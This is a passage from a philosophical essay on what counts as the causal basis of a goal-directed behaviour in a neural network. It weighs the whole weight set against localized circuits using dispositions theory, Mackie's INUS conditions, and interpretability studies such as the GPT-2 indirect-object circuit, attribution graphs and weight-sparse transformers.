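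A minimal sufficient set is also not always an operative one. In the backup network, path *b* is a minimal sufficient set, but it is idle. In the redundant network, both paths are active when $x = 1$, but the pair isn't minimal because either path is sufficient without the other. The argument for the Impotence Thesis assumes that no event can have two operative sufficient conditions. On that assumption, the two paths of the redundant network cannot both be bases, and since they are exactly alike, there is no reason to choose one. McKitrick, who allows several bases for one disposition, would count both. That is the better treatment of this network because it keeps minimality and does not require an arbitrary choice.

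McKitrick admits that her account allows too many properties into a causal basis. Suppose a refrigerator hums, and is such that if it hums, it lowers the temperature. Together, but not separately, these two properties guarantee that the food stays cold. They therefore form a minimal sufficient set, and humming would count as part of what keeps the food cold. Similarly, an irrelevant weight in the network would look essential if we paired "having 1 as the first weight of path *c*" with "being such that, if the first weight of path *c* is 1, $G$ reaches the threshold." McKitrick suggests allowing only natural properties into the set. For a network, a reasonable version of this rule would allow only the weights themselves, or components made of them, and not conditional facts made up for the purpose.

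### INUS conditions

In the joint network, path *a* contributes something, but it is not a basis because it isn't sufficient. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) describes such contributions using the example of a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. But the short-circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, and the other conditions would not have started the fire without the short-circuit.

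Mackie calls the short-circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. "Necessary" here means only that the rest of the condition would not be sufficient by itself. Something else might have taken the short-circuit's place. In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of a result $P$ if, for some $X$ and some $Y$,

$$(A \wedge X) \vee Y$$

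is necessary and sufficient for $P$, while neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. For the fire, $X$ includes the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler, and $Y$ covers all the other ways a fire could have started.

In the redundant network, let $A$ be path *a*, let $X$ be the input $x = 1$, and let $Y$ be the same input together with path *b*. Path *a* is then an INUS condition of the behaviour. In the joint network there is no $Y$, because the behaviour cannot occur without path *a*. Mackie calls such a condition "at least an INUS condition".

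Whether path *b* is necessary depends on which alternative networks we consider. If path *a* had an output weight of 2, it could reach the threshold of 2 by itself, and path *b* would not be necessary. Mackie deals with a similar problem by specifying a causal field, which is the range of cases that a cause is supposed to divide. For example, the answer to "What causes influenza?" depends on whether the question is about human beings in general or only those already exposed to the virus. Likewise, path *b* is necessary among networks made by deleting parts of the joint network, but not among all networks with the same layout.

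An INUS condition need not be a cause on a particular occasion. To count it as one, Mackie usually also requires that the rest of its sufficient condition was present and that no other sufficient condition was. In the redundant network, the two paths belong to different sufficient conditions, and both conditions are present. By this standard neither path caused the behaviour, even though both carried a signal to the output. The input did cause it, because it belongs to both sufficient conditions. Mackie's example is a cricket match in which the injured wicket-keeper, a good batsman, does not bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, and the injury led to both, so the injury caused the loss.

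The conclusion about the input is plausible, but denying that either path caused anything seems too strict. Mackie did not claim that these requirements are always part of what people mean by "cause", and he allowed special cases in which a cause is redundant. In the backup network, the result also depends on what counts as the rival to path *a*. If the rival is the weights of path *b*, it was present, and Mackie's requirement rules out path *a*, the only path that did anything. If the rival is activity in unit $b$, it was absent, and path *a* caused the behaviour. The second reading gives the right answer, so the test for rivals should use activations even though the basis consists of weights.

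Mackie also remarks that a condition can be minimally sufficient at one degree of analysis and not at another. Suppose the joint network's threshold were 1.5. Removing either path would stop the behaviour, so the pair would be minimal at the level of whole paths. But the behaviour would still occur if both output weights were reduced from 1 to 0.75. So whether a basis is minimal depends on whether researchers remove whole paths, single weights or parts of a weight's value.

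### Swamping

Return to the redundant network and add a unit $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with an output weight of −2. When $x = 1$,

$$G = a + b - 2d = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$$

Paths *a* and *b* have the same weights as before, and their units still take the value 1, but the behaviour does not occur. Increasing the input doesn't change this, because $G$ is 0 for every positive $x$.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson used this kind of case to argue for their Distinctness Thesis. Suppose that every fragile thing is fragile because of a certain type of bonding. An object might have that bonding and still not be fragile, because another internal structure "swamped" the bonding's effect. The bonding and the fragility must therefore be different properties. Similarly, the network with unit $d$ has both paths but has lost the disposition.

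One of McKitrick's two replies is that this may only be masking, as when internal supports keep a fragile glass from breaking. By the same reasoning, the network would keep its disposition while unit $d$ masked it. Philosophers disagree about whether part of a thing can mask the thing's own disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view that it cannot to work by Choi, and critics including Clarke, Fara and Ashwell reject that view. Masking seems a strained description of the network, because the intact network never produces the behaviour, whatever the input.

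Her other reply is that the argument misidentifies the basis. If an object can have the bonding without being fragile, the bonding is not sufficient for fragility, so it is not the basis under the 1982 definition. The basis must be the bonding together with the absence of anything that swamps it. This reply works against the argument from swamping, since nothing could have the corrected basis and lack the disposition. It does not answer Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's separate argument from the variety of bases. If fragility were identical both to the structure of a wine glass and to the different structure of an eggshell, those structures would be identical to each other.

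The correction makes a basis harder to establish. Path *a* is sufficient in the redundant network only because nothing subtracts from the output, just as the short-circuit started a fire only because there was no sprinkler. A weaker unit $d$, with an output weight of −1, would leave $G$ at 1, so the behaviour would still occur, but removing either path would now stop it, even though the paths themselves had not changed. So a claim that a few components are sufficient is also a claim that the rest of the network does not cancel them.

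### Core and total realizers

Listing every such absence would be tedious, and people who look for the basis of something usually name only its most conspicuous part. In 1981, Sydney Shoemaker introduced a distinction about realizers that allows for this. Realizers are the lower-level properties in virtue of which a thing has some higher-level property. McKitrick describes causal bases as realizers of dispositions.

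In the standard example, pain, philosophers often take the realizer to be the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. But C-fibres can play their part only because other parts of the nervous system are active too. *Two Views of Realization* (Wilson 2001) therefore distinguishes a core realizer from a total realizer. A core realizer is a state of the part of a system that people most readily identify as playing a crucial causal role. A total realizer is a state of the system that includes the core and is sufficient for the higher-level property. For a blood pressure of 120/80, the core might be clogged arteries and a strong heart, and the total realizer would also include the relevant states of the rest of the circulatory system. It would not include the oxygen in the room, which is a background condition.

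Wilson points out that what counts as the core realizer depends partly on people's questions and on what they already know. If engineers compared several joint networks that all had path *b*, and only some had path *a*, they would naturally call path *a* the core realizer of the behaviour. If the networks differed only in path *b*, they would choose path *b*. Neither path alone is sufficient for the behaviour. The total realizer includes both paths, the absence of a swamping unit, and whatever else belongs to the system. The electricity that runs the computer is a background condition.

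INUS conditions and core realizers are closely related. PhilPapers, an online philosophy index, lists Shoemaker's distinction beside a 1994 proposal by Endicott that explains realization in terms of context-dependent INUS conditions. In the joint network, path *a* is both a core realizer and at least an INUS condition. But calling a part "core" also means judging it the most conspicuous, and Mackie's definition of an INUS condition requires no such judgment.

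A minimal basis may be larger than a core realizer and smaller than a total realizer. Suppose the joint network also contains path *c*, which serves only the other input and output. For the engineers who were comparing networks with and without path *a*, the core realizer is path *a*. The minimal basis is paths *a* and *b*, provided that nothing swamps them. The total realizer also includes path *c* if the system is the whole network, but not if the system is only the part that computes $G$. Wilson makes a similar point about the length of a person's toenails, which is a property of the person but not of their digestive system.

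In the grid agent, an attention head that carries the location of the goal cell might be a core realizer of the steering. The head would not be sufficient for steering without the components that turn the location into a move. So a researcher who says the steering is "in" that head and one who says it depends on most of the network could both be right.

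## The view that the whole weight set is the basis

Someone who thinks that the grid agent's steering depends on most of the network can go further and say that the steering's causal basis is the whole set of trained weights. This view doesn't require searching through the network's parts, and the arguments for it are better than they first appear.

### The case for the view

GPT-2 small is a dense model, which means it applies the same weights to every token. When it processes a 200-token prompt, every weight in the attention heads and MLPs enters the calculation. So does every weight in the table that holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, because GPT-2 uses that table both to read the prompt and to compute the logits at the end. The only unused weights are in the table that holds a vector for each of the 1,024 possible positions. The prompt fills 200 positions, so the other 824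 vectors, about half a per cent of the network's weights, are not used.

The whole set is also the only one that needs no test of sufficiency, since a full copy run in the same way behaves like the original. If researchers keep only some of the weights, they must choose what replaces the rest and test whether the steering survives. A goal-disposition covers an open-ended range of grids, so however many they try, the steering might still fail on another. They also have to assume that the weights they left out do not cancel the effect of those they kept, as unit $d$ cancelled two paths in the small network. The whole set avoids this assumption because it already includes any weights that might cancel the effect of others.

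The argument of *Three theses about dispositions* also gives no reason to expect a small basis. It shows at most that there is a sufficient condition, which could include the whole object. People expect a short description of the basis in glass because chemists found one.

How strongly these points support the view depends on how precisely the manifestation is described. On the interventionist account of causation that Millière and Buckner set out, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. If Y is the exact list of logits, almost every weight in a dense model is a cause, because changing it slightly would alter some logit in some decimal place. But if Y is the agent's turning left, and "left" leads the next-best move by 3 logits, a change in the third decimal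 place doesn't affect the move, and most single weights are probably not causes. Goal-dispositions concern coarsely described outcomes like this one, so the whole-set view is most convincing for a much more exact disposition than the one in question.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Where a dense model has one MLP in a layer, these models have several, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token's vector to the few with the highest scores. If a layer has eight experts and the router picks two, deleting the other six would not change how the layer processes that token.

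Expert routing is a weaker objection to the whole-set view than it may seem, because the agent's next move depends on every token in the description of the grid, and the router chooses experts again for each token in each layer. A description of a few hundred tokens might well use all eight experts in every layer, so computing the move would use nearly all the weights even though each token uses only some of them.

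But if the router never selected a particular expert for grid prompts, that expert would contribute nothing to the steering. A defender could then say that the basis is only the weights used for a given stimulus. Two grids routed to different experts would then have different bases, which is close to the view that the agent has many bases.

### Architecture and code

The weights are not sufficient by themselves, even in a dense model. If a program used the redundant network's four weights but subtracted $b$ from $a$ instead of adding them, $G$ would be 0 and the behaviour would not occur. So either the basis includes more than the weights, or there must be a reason to treat everything else as background.

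Shoemaker's example of the key suggests one such reason. A file of weights might have the disposition to produce steering when a certain type of program runs it, just as the key may have only the disposition to open locks of a certain type. This account is consistent, but it attributes the disposition to the file. The original question was about the network, which is a set of weights arranged in a particular way.

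It seems better to count the architecture as part of the basis, but not the code. The architecture is the formula that determines which activation each weight multiplies and what happens to the result, and the code is one program for carrying out that formula. If engineers rewrite the program in another language and run it on a different chip, the agent should make the same moves, apart from the effects of rounding. If they change the formula, the agent will probably stop steering. Similarly, the arrangement of atoms in a glass is part of what makes it fragile, since a loose heap of the same atoms would not be. The code is more like the electricity, because the network needs some program to run it but could use any of several.

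In practice, people usually mention only the weights. Engineers often compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture, so only the weights differ. They hardly ever put one set of weights into two different architectures, because weights trained for one are usually useless in another. That is a good reason to leave the architecture out of a short answer, but the architecture is still part of the sufficient condition, so the view should say that the basis is all the weights *in their architecture*.

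### The irrelevance objection

A more serious objection is that a sufficient condition can contain idle parts, like path *c* in the small network. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and facts about the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives a counterexample from Kyburg (1965), in which a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this sample is hexed salt, so it dissolves. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the hex is irrelevant to why the salt dissolves. In a similar example from Wesley Salmon (1971), John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who does so gets pregnant, but the pills do not explain why Jones doesn't.

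Being hexed salt is sufficient for dissolving in water, and a sample has this property before anyone puts it in water, but the hex plays no part in the dissolving. The whole weight set may likewise include parts that are irrelevant to the disposition. It must contain whatever weights make the agent steer, but it also contains any that serve only to translate French or find rhymes.

On the whole-set view, all these dispositions have the same basis. Some sharing is normal. Mobile electrons help to explain why copper conducts both electricity and heat, and one weight may likewise serve several behaviours. But on this view, everything the network does has the same basis. The full list of weights, together with the architecture and the prompt, implies that the agent will head for the marked cell and not for the nearest corner. But it doesn't identify which weights would have to be different for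 the agent to head for the corner, which is what someone wants to know when they ask why the network has this goal rather than another.

Salmon proposed to exclude irrelevant factors by using probabilities. Within a population $A$, a factor $C$ is statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ if

$$P(B \mid A \wedge C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

Hexed salt is no more likely to dissolve than other salt, so the hex is irrelevant. One could test a block of weights the same way, by comparing how often the agent steers when the block has its trained values with how often it steers when those values are replaced.

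Testing one block at a time would wrongly suggest that both paths in the redundant network are irrelevant, because removing either one alone makes no difference. Salmon's full account avoids this mistake by considering combinations of factors. In one of his examples, some patients with a streptococcal infection take penicillin and some have a resistant strain. The chance of a quick recovery is the same for three of the four combinations and differs only for patients who take penicillin and do not have a resistant strain. The redundant network has the same pattern. The behaviour stops only when both paths are removed, so both are relevant.

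Large networks have far too many combinations of parts to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$ ways of keeping some and removing others, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Researchers who dismiss part of a network as irrelevant are therefore relying on a tiny sample of the possible tests. The whole-set view has an advantage here because it doesn't require them to dismiss any part.

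### Whether a basis has to explain anything

Defenders of the whole-set view can reply that a causal basis need not be a good explanation. The 1982 definition requires an operative sufficient condition, whereas a good explanation also depends on what people want to know. They can develop this reply using Peter Railton's contrast between the explanations people actually give and an "ideal explanatory text", which would contain all the information about causes and laws relevant to an outcome. Ordinary explanations convey parts of this text. The weights, architecture and prompt might make up most of the ideal text for one of the agent's moves, and a claim about a single attention head would convey a small part of it.

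The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such a text is an ideal, since it might be impossible to compute with and full of irrelevant detail. People who understand an event also usually have no access to the text, so it is hard to see how the text could give them their understanding. With neural networks, researchers have something close to the full text. Anyone can download GPT-2's weights and repeat every step of its calculations. Yet Millière and Buckner say that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be "useless to provide a genuine explanation" of its behaviour in specific contexts. If they are right, access to the ideal text would not be enough to explain that behaviour.

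The reply also fails on some definitions of a basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that whenever an object with the basis meets the stimulus and responds, the basis and the stimulus together must *causally explain* the response. It defines a basis this way partly to allow for masks, which can stop a basis from being sufficient. If this definition is right, a basis does have to explain something, and the irrelevance objection applies directly. Its strength then depends on what counts as a causal explanation. Salmon's account would exclude irrelevant weights, but a more permissive account might not.

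Even the 1982 definition requires a basis to be operative. Hexed salt as a whole is operative only in the loose sense that the salt in it does something. If that sense is enough, then the weights together with the colour of the computer's case are also a basis for the steering, since the 1982 definition doesn't require a basis to be intrinsic. Few defenders would want to accept that. To exclude the colour, they need a test of relevance, and the same test might also exclude many of the weights.

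A better reply is that the whole set is a total realizer of the steering, and total realizers are legitimate. This is correct if the system is the whole network and the set includes the architecture. But it does not rule out a smaller basis inside the network, so someone who thinks the basis is a localized circuit could agree with it.

### Pruning and quantization

Engineers often compress networks so that they need less memory and computation to run. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. For example, a 4-bit weight can take at most 16 values. Pruning removes weights or whole components. Many compressed models still work well, which seems to count against the view that the whole weight set is the basis.

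Quantization is weak evidence against the view that the whole weight set is the basis. It can change nearly every weight's value without removing any weights. If the agent still steers afterwards, the exact values were not necessary, but the agent might still need every weight to be roughly right. The view can accommodate this by allowing each weight a range of values. Pruning is a bigger problem for the view, because if the agent still steers after losing a third of its weights, the full set was not a minimal basis.

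Still, a behaviour may survive compression because other parts of the network make up for the damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this on a simple language task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads known as retrieval heads find the right name in the text and raise its logit. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary".

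In one test on Pythia-410M, the weights of ten retrieval heads were reduced to 4 bits with a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution to the score fell by 1.70 logits, but the score itself fell by only 0.54, because changes elsewhere in the network offset the other 1.16 logits, or about two-thirds of the loss. Anyone who looked only at the output would have greatly underestimated the heads' contribution.

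More careful rounding did much less damage to the heads themselves. In Pythia-2.8B, where the intact model scored 4.30, the heads' direct contribution fell by less than half a logit no matter how many heads Gupta and colleagues quantized. The loss was largest when they quantized 170 heads. This suggests that many weights can change without much effect, even before the rest of the network compensates.

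The rest of the network compensated less in larger models. Under quantization, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the model with 410 million weights to 0.91 in one with 12 billion, though not steadily. Gupta and colleagues also switched off half the attention heads. When they included as many of the most important retrieval heads as possible in that half, the network still made up part of the loss on average, but larger models made up less. With more typical selections, there was no steady trend with model size. A small model that works well after compression is therefore poor evidence that a large one will.

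A model can also change internally in ways that don't show up in its overall performance. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Evan Duan, who quantized the model Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits. The model became slightly better at predicting text, but 18.7 per cent of its active features (patterns of activation that a separate network had picked out) became less accurate. They also cite a 2025 study by Manpreet Singh and Hassan Sajjad, in which quantizing models to 4 or 8 bits had little effect on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Earlier work had found that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while getting different questions right. Similarly, a grid agent that solved 80 out of 100 grids both before and after compression might have lost ten of the original 80 and gained ten others, so it would steer in a different range of circumstances.

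These results are about names, text prediction and confidence, so they do not show how far a network could be compressed before it lost a goal-disposition. But if someone pruned the grid agent until any further cut would stop it from steering, the remaining weights would be the pruned agent's whole weight set and, in their architecture, a minimal basis for its steering. They might not be the weights that produced the steering in the original agent. In the small backup network, for example, pruning could remove path *a* and leave only path *b*, the idle backup.

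## The view that a localized circuit is the basis

Pruning can keep weights that were idle in the original network. Circuit researchers instead try to find the components that produce a behaviour in the intact network. On the circuit view, the causal basis of the grid agent's steering is a small set of attention heads, neurons and connections, and the rest of the network only supplies the conditions in which that set works.

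### The case for the view

Defenders of the circuit view can treat most of a network like the oxygen a match needs to light. People explain the match's flammability by the chemicals on its head, because a plain wooden stick struck in the same air doesn't light. Similarly, the grid agent needs components that track word order and produce well-formed text to move toward the goal cell, but it would need them just as much to move away from it.

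This view fits a common account of explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, saying what would have happened if things had been different, and making some control over it possible. A circuit meets this standard better than the whole weight set does, because it leaves out weights irrelevant to the steering. It also helps predict what interventions such as activation patching will do.

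The comparison with oxygen is imperfect because oxygen is outside the match, whereas the rest of the network is part of the thing that has the disposition. But circuit researchers rely on tests that can show whether part of a network is only background. If it is, holding it at its average activity should leave the behaviour intact, just as a match lights equally well in any ordinary room.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

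Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described what became the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied the task that Gupta and colleagues later used, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They made sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the right name's average lead was 3.56 logits.

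A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find heads that carry out these steps. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence that had three unrelated names. The change could reach the output through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other attention heads. Replacing the contributions of three heads in the later layers cut the lead sharply. They then looked for the heads that influence these three, and so on towards the start of the network.

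The circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. *Induction heads* produce a similar signal using information about the first "John" that *previous token heads* have copied to the word after it. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") collect these signals from the second "John" and use them to turn the attention of three *name mover heads* away from that name. The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

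The circuit also has two *negative name mover heads*, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, perhaps because this reduces the loss from confident mistakes in training. Eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying if someone removes the name mover heads.

Wang and colleagues give detailed evidence for these roles. For example, they calculated what each name mover head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads, one for the repeated name and one for its position, and found that the position signal mattered more.

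The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.1 per cent, which counts each head separately at every position in the sentence. The 18 per cent figure is more relevant to a causal basis because a head has the same weights at every position. The 26 heads hold about 4 per cent of the network's weights.

However, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, which hold nearly half of the weights, running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads are not sufficient without the MLPs. The heads are a good candidate for the core realizer of the behaviour, but anyone who calls them the whole basis has to treat the MLPs as a background condition.

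The circuit supported a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence instead repeated "John", the name that already appeared twice, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

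### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average lead of the right name when only the circuit $C$ works normally. Every other head outputs its average value over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Let $M$ be the full model.

A circuit is *faithful* if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. The 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the full model's lead. This test corresponds only roughly to the condition that a basis be sufficient, because faithfulness concerns an average over many prompts, whereas the basis of a surefire disposition must guarantee the manifestation every time. The test also shows only that the circuit is sufficient given the MLPs and the average activity of the other heads.

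A circuit is *complete* if it keeps behaving like the full model as parts of it fail. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". In the small backup network, path *a* is faithful by itself, because $G$ is 1 with or without path *b*. But it isn't complete. Removing path *a* leaves a circuit with nothing in it and $G = 0$, while the full network falls back on path *b* and still reaches 1. A complete circuit must therefore include path *b*, even though path *b* does nothing in the intact network. Here the test departs from the 1982 definition, which requires a basis to operate. In effect, completeness asks for the basis of the original disposition together with the bases of the dispositions to produce the same behaviour after various kinds of damage.

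Wang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, then comparing the two. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but not when a search procedure chose subsets to make the difference as large as possible. The worst subset gave a difference of 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the model's original lead for the correct name, so the circuit is missing something that the model can use.

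A circuit is *minimal*, in Wang and colleagues' sense, if every component $v$ matters after the removal of *some* set $K$ of other components, meaning that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. This is weaker than the requirement that a basis be minimal. The pair of paths in the backup network passes, because each path matters once the other has gone, but the pair is not a minimal basis, because path *a* is sufficient without path *b*. The test is closer to asking whether each component is at least an INUS condition. It would still exclude path *c*, which never affects $G$. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the lead by as little as 1 per cent of its original value.

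The tests can favour different circuits. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its lead was within 0.1 logits of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was within 0.46, but the simpler circuit was much less complete. Someone looking for a causal basis in the 1982 sense has reason to prefer the simpler circuit, because idle backup heads do not operate and the negative heads operate *against* the manifestation, so neither group belongs in a minimal basis for it.

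### How much depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the figure of 87 per cent depends heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the score rose, and with the circuit's own word positions its median was well over 100 per cent. The score fell when they replaced outputs with values from another prompt instead of an average, or when they ablated the heads at every position in the sentence. Averaging the percentages for each sentence also gave a much higher result than calculating one percentage from the averages. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

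Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a written program instead of training, so the correct circuit should be known. One of these calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections supplies only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. But replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so by this test the connection seems not to belong. They conclude that a set of prompts does not determine the best circuit until someone also specifies the ablation.

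Part of this problem is a question about which disposition is under study. Miller and colleagues point out that ablating with zeros finds what makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, while ablating with averages finds what makes it output one name rather than the other. These are different dispositions and can have different bases, so choosing an ablation is like choosing one of Mackie's causal fields. But the order in which researchers average their results does not correspond to any difference in the disposition, so the circuit view cannot explain away the variation this order produces, and the 87 per cent is a rough figure.

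### Circuits on new prompts

Some critics have tested the indirect-object circuit on individual prompts and on new kinds of sentence. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports that the circuit's output can be very different from the full model's even on the original task, especially in sentences with a romantic context. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes two variants of the task that the circuit should not be able to solve if it works as Wang and colleagues thought. The circuit solved both, and performed much better on them than the full model did. This second result is a problem for the circuit view because the account of how the heads work must be incomplete, and some other part of the model must be interfering with them on these prompts, as unit $d$ does in the small network.

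In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the prompts for four tasks without changing the tasks themselves, for instance by adding a third person or switching from active to passive sentences. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Across three models, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. None of the seven indirect-object pairs in GPT-2 small transferred in both directions.

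Some of the failures were large. One task is to name the object in a particular box, given a list of what each box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth (a score of 1 matches the full model). However, all nine pairs for a task about continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions, so some circuits cover a range of prompts.

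Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit need not be a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But by searching on an even mixture of both tasks, they found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

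Other work has found circuits to be more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, using three different samples of prompts, and the resulting circuits shared 80 to 100 per cent of their connections. This shows that the method is reliable for one kind of prompt, but it doesn't show that the circuit would work on other kinds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also raises the possibility that one set of prompts has several quite different faithful circuits.

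These results matter more for goals than for grammar, because goals have to persist across different circumstances. A circuit that researchers found on small empty grids might not be what makes the agent go around walls, so they would have to test it on both empty grids and grids with walls.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large units that often have several unrelated roles. Single neurons often do too, apparently because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of a language model's MLPs using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, they can then draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributes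 to later features and to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to activate features for saying "Austin", although there is also a shortcut that skips Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because they changed the model itself and not just the substitute.

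The graphs leave a lot unexplained. With the best set of features for a small test model, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest words. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by adding "error nodes", which contain whatever the features missed. The corrected graph matches the original's output exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what produced them. In one graph, features accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output by a strict measure and 80 per cent by a more lenient one.

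The method also takes where the attention heads attend as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it copying "B" from the right option but not how it knew which option was right. The graphs also normally include only active features, so they miss suppressed ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and it can answer a question about a famous person partly because features for familiar names suppress them.

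Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The error nodes change from prompt to prompt and may contain part of what makes the difference, so the remainder can't be assumed to be a background condition like the oxygen around a match. Each graph also describes a single manifestation, whereas the basis would have to lie in the connections that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues interpreted these connections for the addition of small numbers but found them hard to understand in most other cases.

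### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

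In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or similarly small units, and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

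These circuits come closer to meeting the conditions for a causal basis than the circuit in GPT-2 small does. Holding everything outside them at its average activity preserved performance, and removing only the circuits badly damaged it. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name mover heads reduced the lead by only 5 per cent.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A long list should dilute the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar mechanism.

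That evidence is indirect, and the small circuits show only that a network *can* have a localized basis when its training forces it to. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) needed 189 attention heads to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Those heads performed better alone than the intact model did, but they are not the minimal set that the idea of a sparse circuit calls for.

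Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They suggest training a bridged model on one narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking.

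## The view that the basis is a pattern spread across the weights

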